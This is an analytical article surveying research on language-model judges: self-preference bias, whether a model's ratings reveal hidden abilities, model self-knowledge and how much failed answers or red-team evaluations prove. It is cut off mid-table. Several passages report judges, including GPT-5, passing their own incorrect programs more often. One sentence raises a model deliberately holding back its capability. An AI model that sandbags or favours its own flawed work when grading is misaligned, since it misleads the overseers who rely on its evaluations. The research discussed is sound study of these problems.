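*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found that models don't simply endorse whatever they have written. The researchers had ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, write questions meant to help them recognize their own answers later. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing the purpose. The researchers then showed each model its own answer next to one or more answers from other models and asked it to pick the one it had written.

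No model could consistently recognize its own answers. Weaker models generally picked the stronger model's answer, and stronger models picked their own. For example, Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time, worse than chance. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues concluded that models look for the best answer, regardless of who wrote it.

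A weaker model can therefore rate another answer above its own default output. But the preferred answer came from a stronger model, so the rating is little evidence of whether the weaker one could have written it. The experiment did not test whether people would also prefer the stronger models' answers, although the order roughly matched a public ranking of the models' general abilities, except for GPT-4.

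Models can also agree with one another and disagree with people. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between product descriptions written by a person and by GPT-4. All five chose GPT-4's description in 77% to 95% of cases, while people chose it in 36%. If models share a taste that people don't, agreement among several judge models isn't good evidence that a text is better.

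### Separating bias from deserved preference

Self-preference is a bias only if a judge model rates its own text higher than the text's quality warrants. How often a model picks its own text is a poor measure of this bias, because a model that writes the best answers should pick them most of the time.

Some studies therefore count only cases where another standard, such as an answer key, shows that the judge's own answer was worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't enough, because a judge often can't tell which answer is better on questions it got wrong. If it guesses, it will pick its own worse answer about half the time, even with no bias towards itself.

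They replace the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. Suppose a judge picks its own bad answer over a good one 50% of the time, and other models' bad answers over the same good one 45% of the time. Only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference. The table shows some of their results.

| Judge and task | Chance of picking its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
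|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended requests | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B, open-ended requests | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, competition math | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have reported. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was sometimes large, especially for bigger models. The evidence is weaker for writing than for math, because other models decided which summary or reply was inferior. Most of the judges were also from 2024 or earlier.

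### Twenty judges and pairs of equal quality

Another way to measure self-preference is to have models compare equally good texts. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models respond to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response out of 10, and the researchers counted two responses as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged its own responses against equal ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured self-preference as the rate at which a model chose its own response in both orders, minus the rate at which it chose a designated response in both orders when neither was its own.

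Eight models favored their own responses, nine disfavored them, and three showed no significant difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat favored its own responses most, choosing them in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored its own most, choosing them in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%.

The baseline does not remove a judge's general taste in style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It includes each pair of other models' responses twice, designating each response once. A judge that always prefers the longer response therefore chooses the designated one half the time, so its baseline is 50%, as it would be if it always preferred the shorter one. If the judge's own responses are usually long, its preference for length will still count as self-preference. For the same reason, the baseline is low for a judge whose verdicts depend on the order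 of the responses. Llama 3.2 3B seems unbiased, with 0.7% on both measures, because it almost never gave the same verdict in both orders.

The "equal quality" label also depends on scores from two models, which had a rank correlation of only 0.66. If both models overrated Claude's responses, Claude could seem to disfavor itself just by judging correctly. When people checked deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

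### A shared taste without an own-model premium

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the experiment by Laurito and colleagues. The same five models had written the descriptions and chosen between them and human ones, so Żatuchin could ask whether each model was especially fond of its own. With every combination of writer and judge included, the *own-model premium* is

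$$\gamma = \text{average choice rate for own text} - \text{average choice rate for other models' text}$$

Because each model appears equally often as writer and judge in both averages, differences in writing ability or in general liking for model text cancel out. The premium was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for paper abstracts and 5.4 for films. The combined premium was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6; exact test $p = 0.14$). The experiment would very probably have detected a premium of 5 points, but it can't rule out one of 2 or 3.

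Each choice was between a model's text and a person's, so the study doesn't show what happens when a judge compares its own text directly with another model's. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the result bears on that business.

The same calculation gave a premium of 14.8 points in a different experiment, where four models used either a passage from a search or one written by a model. But a model's own passage also repeats what the model already treats as true, so a preference for that passage could come from its content rather than its style.

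### Newer judges in medicine

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of self-preference in current models. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with no labels showing which model wrote them. The study measured bias as the difference between the average rank the other seven models gave an answer and the rank given by the model that wrote it. The table's middle columns are calculated from the study's published win rates and differences.

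| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

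All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The differences aren't fully comparable across judges, because Claude Opus 5 put its own answer first almost every time, so its difference was close to the largest possible given the other judges' rankings.

A blinded review by physicians was still incomplete, so nobody knows which judges were right. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers might deserve a place near the top, but the judges can't all be right. The average place in any ranking of eight answers is 4.5, and the judges gave their own answers an average place of 3.4. As a group, they must have ranked their own answers about 1.1 places too high, whatever the correct ranking is.

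The choice of measure matters here too. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them much higher, apparently because it was a strict marker overall but less strict with its own answers. When the researchers revealed who had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges therefore didn't need to know an answer was theirs to favor it, and were probably responding to something in the text.

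### Whether precise criteria help

Language models can still favor their own outputs when a judgment is broken into precise yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains no commas. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own.

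On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to approve its own incorrect programs as those of unrelated models. That ratio may overstate its bias, since GPT-5's remaining bugs are probably harder to spot than those of weaker models. Roytburg and colleagues' baseline would be a useful check because it compares failures on the same question.

Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on medical conversations, using criteria that doctors had written. Self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, though this was measured against the majority vote of five other judges. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. Two Llama models scored their own outputs more harshly than other models' outputs, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the bias can go in either direction.

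In tests with checkable criteria, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs directly than when they assessed each one alone. This may partly explain why Żatuchin found so little self-preference, since no judge in that experiment had to choose between its own text and another model's. A majority vote among judges from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and a vote can't correct a taste that all the judges share.

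### Length, order and familiar text

Some biases affect a model's ratings of its own alternatives even when it doesn't favor its own text. Ten of the 12 judges in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues favored longer responses more often than people did. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer medical answers may well be more complete, so some of that advantage could be deserved. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers kept high scores even after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

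The order in which a judge sees two texts can matter as much as their content. In the runs where Żatuchin could check this, the judge chose by position on a median of 40% of items, and in one run on 84%. GPT-3.5 picked the second text about nine times in ten when judging GPT-4's film summaries. Showing each pair in both orders prevents position bias from favoring either text, but it pulls the results towards 50% and can hide a real preference. Davidson and colleagues found that longer texts made position bias stronger.

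A bias toward familiar text is more troublesome, because it makes the rating depend on sequence probability. Familiarity is usually measured by *perplexity*, which is low when a text's average log-probability per token is high. According to both Żatuchin and Ansari and colleagues, Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that judge models rate low-perplexity text more highly than people do, whoever wrote it.

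If so, a judge's rating of a text partly repeats its generator score. The judge will tend to favor the default output over an unusual alternative for the same reason that it produced the default. Very probable text can be dull or repetitive, so this bias could lead a model to reject its own better writing. It would also make an unfavorable rating of the default output more informative, because such a rating goes against the bias.

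Familiarity can't explain everything, though. A model presumably assigns its own text a higher probability than most other text, yet nine of the 20 judges in Yang and colleagues' study disfavored their own responses. Żatuchin's result is easier to reconcile with familiarity, because if models write as similarly as Jiang and colleagues found, the others' text may be almost as familiar to each model as its own.

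A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would ask people to choose between a model's default output and the alternative the model rates highest, with the two matched for length and unlabeled. If people usually chose the alternative, the model's rating would have identified better writing.

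## Whether a model's ratings show a hidden capability

Suppose that readers do prefer the answer a model rates highest to its default output. It is tempting to conclude that the model can do better than it usually does. The argument has four steps:

1. The model rates answer B above its default output A.
2. The rating tracks quality, so B really is better than A.
3. Whoever can tell that B is better has what it takes to produce B.
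4. So the default output understates what the model can do.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. The first two are true for some tasks but not others. The third is false in general, but a weaker version of the argument works without it.

### Who wrote the better answer

Premise 1 doesn't specify where B came from. If B was one of the model's own samples, that sample already shows that the model can write B, and the rating shows only that the model could have picked it out. If someone else supplied B, the rating is the only evidence that the model can write it, and the argument depends entirely on premise 3.

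Some of the clearest recent results use supplied answers. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can write as people did in the century up to 1930, for example what an American Quaker periodical might have said in the 1860s about the treatment of Native Americans. The best model scored 71.7 out of 100 for writing such passages, while authentic ones average 90. The researchers then took answers that had scored less than half marks and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between its own answer and the authentic text. The reasoning models chose the authentic text 71–84% of the time.

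Guessing would identify the authentic text 50% of the time. If we correct for guessing as we did with the basketball scores, the models recognized it in 42–68% of cases. They could often name the signs of imitation in their own answers, so they weren't just remembering texts from their training data. But people in the past wrote every B in this test, so the test doesn't show that a model could have written one.

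In other tests, premise 1 usually fails. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and specify what a good reply to each should contain. They then had 22 models compare their own replies with a clinician's reply that met a requirement the model had missed. The models chose the clinician's reply only 10.4% of the time. When the alternative came from another model, they chose it 34.0% of the time.

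The models usually answered correctly when the researchers showed them the missed requirement and asked which reply met it. Weighted by importance, 85% of the missed requirements were ones the models could match to the right reply but did not treat as making that reply better. Only 4% were ones they could not match to the right reply.

Models can also be poor at spotting their own mistakes when they have no other answer to compare with. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles. It accepted all of its right answers and more than 95% of its wrong ones when asked whether they were right. It might still have preferred the right answer to a wrong one if it had seen both.

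### Whether the preferred answer is better

Premise 2 must hold for the particular B in question, so ratings that agree with people's on average may not be enough. The earlier judge's ratings combined equal amounts of quality and noise, so an answer rated two points above average would on average be only about one point better. Choosing B because of its high rating therefore makes it look better than it is. Any systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers, adds to the problem.

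Length had some effect in the crisis study. The models preferred the clinician's reply 5.3% of the time when it was shortest relative to their own and 15.8% when it was longest. But length wasn't the main reason for their choices, because they still preferred their own replies in 92.8% of pairs of similar length. The models often defended what they had left out. In 39.4% of their explanations for missing information about where to get help, they argued that the omission was right.

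Rein and colleagues say their study can't settle whether the models or the clinicians judged better. Either way, the argument for hidden capability fails in these cases, because the models' default replies were better than the alternatives if the models were right, and their ratings did not track quality if the clinicians were right.

### Recognizing an answer without being able to produce it

An art critic who has never been able to paint can still tell a good painting from a bad one. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may recognize it at once in a list, because they have stored the name but can't retrieve it. Premise 3 is false in both cases.

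A model that chooses between answers also has more information than a model that writes one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that adding a right answer and several wrong ones to a question changes the task from generating an answer to distinguishing the right answer from the wrong ones. The paper reports 83% accuracy on a version of TruthfulQA from separating the options, because right and wrong options differ in statistically detectable ways.

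One defense of premise 3 is that a good enough judge can always produce the answer by checking every possibility. This works only if there are few possibilities and the judge hardly ever accepts a wrong one. When right answers are rare, most of the answers that even a fairly accurate judge accepts are wrong, as we saw earlier. There are far too many possible 200-token texts to check, so saying the model "has what it takes" to produce B means little more than that B has a probability above zero.

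Rein and colleagues measured how often a model that recognized a flaw in its reply then fixed it. They took 300 conversations in which a model had preferred the clinician's reply and correctly named what its own lacked. They gave the model its explanation and asked it to write the reply it would now send. The new reply met the missed requirement 53.2% of the time.

So even models that recognized the better reply and could explain why it was better often failed to write one like it. The figure is only a rough measure of their ability, because some explanations may have been too vague to help, and some new replies might have met the requirement without any explanation, since a second try often differs from the first.

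### Adding a selection step

A better version of the argument drops premise 3. If the model writes several answers, rates them and returns the one it rates highest, the model and its selection step form a system that produces B without help from another model or a person. If the same model both writes and rates the answers, it seems fair to say that the model can produce B.

I think this reply is right, but it applies only to answers that appear among the model's own samples, so it doesn't support claims about supplied answers. It also makes the capability depend on the number of samples and the quality of the judge. Suppose 10% of a model's samples are as good as B, and the model picks a good one 60% of the time when there is at least one. With 16 samples, there is at least one good sample 81% of the time, so the system returns a good one 49% of the time. The model's rating of a supplied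 B gives no information about the 10%, and someone who builds the system can measure its performance directly.

The reply also includes the concession that the default output accurately shows what the model does without the extra step. The default output and the extra step are harder to separate when a model thinks before answering, because it may already write and reject several drafts in its thinking. Its default output then includes some selection, and an added selection step may improve it less.

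### Three different gaps

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study of how assistants handle changing preferences, shows why sampling several answers isn't enough to find out what a model can do. In one example, a user says she likes savory food, later mentions exploring bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy something sweet. An assistant should act on a settled preference but ask, check or offer options when the preference is unclear. The researchers had people compare replies to find out which strategies users accept in each situation, then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

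In one test, the models chose from four replies, two of which used an acceptable strategy. In the other, they wrote their own replies. The third column shows the multiple-choice results corrected for guessing.

| The user's preference | Chose an acceptable reply | Corrected for guessing | Wrote an acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 90.3% | 81% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 65% | 36.9% |
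| Revised | 83.5% | 67% | 47.9% |

The correction removes the gap for settled preferences. It leaves gaps of 28 points for uncertain preferences and 19 points for revised ones, because the models usually kept acting on the old preference.

When the researchers told the models which strategy to use, the models carried it out on 95% of turns, so they were able to write acceptable replies. Naming the strategy gives away part of the answer, but the models usually got that part right when choosing between replies. More general help, such as definitions of the strategies or an instruction to reason step by step, didn't consistently improve the results.

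Sampling five replies and keeping the one with the best scores also had almost no effect. If each reply to an uncertain preference had an independent 37% chance of being acceptable, five would include an acceptable one 90% of the time, so the models must have kept making the same choice on a given turn. Someone who relied on sampling would have concluded that the models couldn't write a better reply, even though one specific instruction got them to.

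A high rating for B can therefore go with three quite different situations:

| Situation | What it takes to get B | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A better request brings it out | One reply to a more specific prompt | The models used the right strategy on 95% of turns when told which one it was |
| It needs sampling and selection | Several samples, from which the model picks B | Qwen-2 72B went from 8.8% to 25.8% on small sudokus by filtering its own solutions |
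| Recognition without production | No prompt or number of samples tried so far has worked | For 9% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, a probe ranked the right answer first although it was missing from 1,000 samples |

If a better request produces B, the default output understates what a user could get from a single reply. If B needs sampling and selection, the default understates what a user could get with more computation. If the model recognizes B but neither method produces it, the default may be as good as anything the model can write. That last conclusion is always provisional, because a new prompt might still produce B.

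### Producing an answer the model does not prefer

A model can also produce B without rating it above A. Rein and colleagues read 200 conversations in which a model had recognized a crisis but missed a required step in directing the user to help. In 25 of the 120 conversations with several turns, the model had directed the user to human help in an earlier reply but left this out of the final one, so it could clearly write such advice. Rein and colleagues treat a model's preference for the better reply as an upper bound on its hidden competence, but it is an upper bound only if a model can't write replies it doesn't prefer.

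A model might also hold back deliberately, and ratings alone do not separate this from ordinary failure.

A model's answers to questions about grammar and word choice can also differ from the probabilities it assigns. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. In one experiment, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". They also asked the models which of the two words was more likely to come next. Across four experiments, comparing probabilities gave results at least as good as asking the models, with few exceptions. The two measures agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word.

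A model can therefore tend to write the right word and still do worse when asked which word is right. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to questions as performance. Roni Katzir had argued against making this distinction for language models, because a person may correct a grammatical mistake with more time, whereas extra time doesn't change a model's probabilities. That is true of a single prediction, but a model can often correct an error if it sees a few examples or writes out its reasoning first.

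*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) added probes to the comparison. On average, models scored lowest when asked questions, higher when measured by their probabilities and highest when measured with probes. For syntax, they scored 56.1% when asked and 97% with a probe. Part of this gap may exist because the probe was trained on labeled sentences, although the researchers lowered its score to account for what a probe could learn from random numbers. Post-training improved the models' answers to questions about grammar but hardly changed the probe results, which suggests that it mainly helped the models use what they had already learned.

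These were small or old models, and the pattern changes with size. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked directly. A direct question may therefore be the better test of grammatical knowledge in current large models. The two methods still often gave different results for the same pair. Their agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

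### Whether models know what they can do

If ratings can't show whether a model could have written B, perhaps we could ask the model directly. A reliable answer would require some access to its own abilities, beyond general knowledge of the task.

Song, Mahowald and Hu tested whether language models have special access to their own probabilities. For each pair of sentences, they measured how strongly a model favored one sentence when asked, and how strongly its probabilities favored it. If a model has special access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The models' answers contained information about English, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of a similar model. This was true even for copies of a model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and for random strings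 of words, where there was no right answer for the models to agree on.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that can't be worked out from the input, and the model must represent something about those states, for example that an answer was a guess. A rating of B doesn't meet the first condition, because the whole text of B is in the prompt and another model could rate it just as well. A better test would use pairs of equally good answers, one that the model sometimes writes and one that it never writes, and ask the model which it could have written.

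Some evidence suggests that models have self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character. The models did better than other models trained on the same facts. But they failed on several features of longer responses, possibly because they predict a response by simulating it internally and can't do this for a long one. Essays, proofs and programs are long, so the method fails on the tasks where a hidden ability would matter most. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

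Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which problems they were more likely to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Claude models seemed to be improving.

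In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. A model that knew exactly which jobs it could do would have earned an average of 50 cents per job, and one that accepted every job would have earned nothing. After seeing their own failures, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly because they declined more jobs. They had hardly improved at telling which jobs they could do.

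Newer agents are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), open models that predicted their success on command-line tasks from the descriptions alone overestimated it by 13 to 41 percentage points. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after it. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), by contrast, all eight models' estimates of how much of a task they had completed were more accurate afterward, though still too high. The two results are compatible because estimates can be closer to the truth on average and still separate successes from failures less well.

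Even a good prediction may not come from self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence because both models may have learned little. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. When also given Llama's answers, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

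Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared 12 models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". In the capability part of the study, the models saw the actual test questions and predicted success rates in different subjects. A model's predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.43 with its real success rates, and its predictions about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.40. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's real success rates.

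Mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to individual models. This left little model-specific variation for the ratings to reflect, so the result doesn't show that models lack self-knowledge about capability. But it does mean that a model's rating of whether it could do better is mostly evidence about how hard the task is for models in general.

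## What one response shows about what a model knows

In 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen remarked that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Branwen was answering critics who had tried one prompt, got a silly reply and concluded that the model could not do the task.

In *GPT-3* (2020), Arram Sabeti concluded that a model's failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. His small experiment in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) supports this. GPT-3 often gave straight answers to absurd questions, such as saying that a blade of grass has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added an introduction telling the model to answer nonsense with "yo be real". With a longer version of this prompt, GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 new nonsense questions, but it also flagged some sensible ones, including how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti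 noticed that both of the prompt's example questions starting with "How" were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, and GPT-3 then answered the hard drive question correctly.

The first half of Branwen's remark is too strong, because a right answer can be a lucky guess. The second half is correct that failure can't prove a model lacks a fact, but it is misleading because repeated failure under varied conditions can make that likely.

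### When a right answer is good evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If $S$ means that the model has stored the fact and $R$ is its reply, then

$$\frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(\text{not } S \mid R)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(R \mid \text{not } S)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the reply is with and without the stored fact. A reply that is equally likely either way gives no evidence about whether the model has stored the fact.

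Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, give the example of the actor Jean Marais. A model can answer that his native language was French just because his name looks French. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has stored this fact, and that it would answer correctly 90% of the time if it had and guess French 80% of the time if it hadn't. A correct answer then raises our estimate from 50% to only 53%. For a question that a model without the relevant fact would guess right only 2% of the time, such as the name of an obscure bassist, a correct answer would raise our estimate from 50% to 98%.

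Dong and colleagues designed a measure called KaRR to discount easy guesses. For a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$,

$$\text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}}$$

Here $P(o \mid s)$ is an average over many relations and $P(o \mid r)$ is an average over many subjects. Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.30 when asked for Shakespeare's occupation, 0.02 on average after other phrases about Shakespeare, and 0.003 on average for other people's occupations. The two ratios are 15 and 100, and KaRR is about 39. The calculation also covers different names and wordings, because a model's answer can depend on which name is used. Alpaca 7B, for example, called Shakespeare a playwright but called the "Swan of Avon", his nickname, a boatman.

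On a sample of 410 facts, KaRR had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human assessments of what models knew, compared with 0.17 for an older fill-in-the-blank test. It doesn't fully solve the Marais problem, because a French-looking name makes "French" more probable than it is for other people. The second ratio is therefore high even if the model has learned nothing about Marais. KaRR also needs output probabilities, which nobody can calculate exactly for a model that thinks before answering, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

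### How far one wrong answer should lower the belief

Suppose that a strong model gives a wrong answer to a question that is hard to guess. The model has stored 95% of facts of this kind, but can't recall a fifth of those when asked a plain question. It answers correctly in 98% of samples if it can recall the fact, and in 2% if it can't or never stored it. These numbers are illustrative, but the first two are roughly what Calderon and colleagues found for the best models without thinking.

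Before anyone asks, there is a 76% chance that the model can recall the fact, a 19% chance that it has stored the fact but can't recall it, and a 5% chance that it never stored it. The probability that the fact is stored after one wrong answer is

$$\frac{0.76 \times 0.02 + 0.19 \times 0.98}{0.76 \times 0.02 + 0.19 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = 0.80$$

The model has probably stored the fact despite its wrong answer. The wrong answer is much stronger evidence about recall than about storage. The chance that the model can recall the fact when asked plainly falls from 76% to 6%.

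The table also includes other failures. It assumes that thinking recovers half of the stored facts the model can't otherwise recall, and leads to a right answer for 10% of the facts it never stored. In a four-option question, the model picks the right answer for 80% of the stored facts it can't recall even after thinking, and for 30% of the facts it never stored.

| Evidence so far | Chance that the fact is stored |
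|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| One wrong answer | 80% |
| Eight wrong answers to the same question | 79% |
| Also wrong with thinking on | 68% |
| Also picks a wrong option out of four | 38% |

After one wrong answer, seven more to the same question barely lower the chance that the model has stored the fact, because whatever prevented recall the first time will usually prevent it again. Someone who treated all eight as independent evidence would put that chance below 0.01%. Two failures of a different kind lower the chance far more than seven repeats do.

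The conclusion also depends on the share of such facts the model has stored. If a smaller model had stored only 14% of them but recalled those equally well, one wrong answer would lower the chance that it had stored the fact in question from 14% to 3%. The same answer leaves it unclear whether a strong model has stored the fact, but makes it very likely that a weak one has not.

### No success in n tries

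Another calculation needs no starting belief. As in the pass@k formula, the chance of no success in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. We can find the value of $p$ that makes this 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. Any success rate above $3/n$ would produce $n$ failures in a row less than 5% of the time, so we can rule it out with 95% confidence.

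| Tries without success | 1 | 8 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate not ruled out | 95% | 31% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% |

Doctors use this "rule of three" for complications that haven't yet occurred in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. For a language model, a single failure rules out only success rates above 95%.

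The bound applies only to one prompt at one sampling setting, because $p$ depends on both. The online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* gives an extreme case. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 can return the same wrong answer every time, even if sampling at a higher temperature and ranking the results would nearly always find the right one, so a thousand repeats provide no more evidence than one. Similarly, the runs of 1,000 failures in *Inside-Out* put the success rate below about 0.3% only for the one short prompt used.

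Researchers can support a broader claim by drawing prompts at random from those that users might write. If the model fails on 100 such prompts, tried once each, its average success rate across all the prompts users might write is probably below 3%. A rare prompt could still work every time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches a version of Branwen's asymmetry for tests that try to get harmful output from a model. If a procedure would report a false finding with probability $\varepsilon$, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by $1/\varepsilon$. When even capable models rarely produce such output, failing to get it barely changes the odds.

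But a failure can be strong evidence under Kaur's formulas. If a procedure succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If those rates are 90% and 85%, five failures in a row divide the odds by less than eight. Similarly, a failed knowledge test is informative if a model that knew the fact would almost certainly have passed.

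Many evaluations don't include enough trials to support the claims based on them. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) defines a capability as absent when its success rate is below a stated threshold. By this standard, several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. The paper also proposes checking results as they come in, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

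### What "know" could mean

These calculations are about whether a model has stored a fact or can state it, but "know" can mean more than that. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

| To know something is to have | What one right answer shows | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
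|---|---|---|---|
| A true belief that fits all one's other beliefs | One of many answers needed | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| A true belief with a justification | Little, unless it comes with sound reasons | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| The claim in one's store of knowledge | Everything, if stating a claim is enough | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| A true belief reached by aiming at the truth | Little, because the route is hidden | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
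| A true belief that leads to correct predictions on relevant matters | One of several answers needed | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed |

Only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists took part, so small differences between the groups mean little. The definition that had the most support in both groups, or tied for the most, is also one of the hardest to test from outputs. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking for evidence inside the model, such as whether it distinguishes reliable training data from unreliable data.

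Llama 3 8B's answers about platypuses illustrate the differences. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. So by the first definition, it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. By the second it does, because it gave correct reasons when asked to explain step by step. It also meets the last definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

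The verdict under the first definition seems harsh. Many people who know about platypuses would also say no if asked whether mammals lay eggs, because they would assume the question is about mammals in general. The second verdict may be too generous, since a model's stated reasons may not be what led it to the answer.

The first definition reverses Branwen's asymmetry, because one clear contradiction can show that a model's beliefs don't all fit together, while no single right answer can show that they do. Calderon and colleagues use two standards that differ in the same way. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one task, and as not recalled if it fails one question, although each pass or fail depends on several responses.

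### What different tests reveal and cost

After a wrong answer, there are several ways to look further:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
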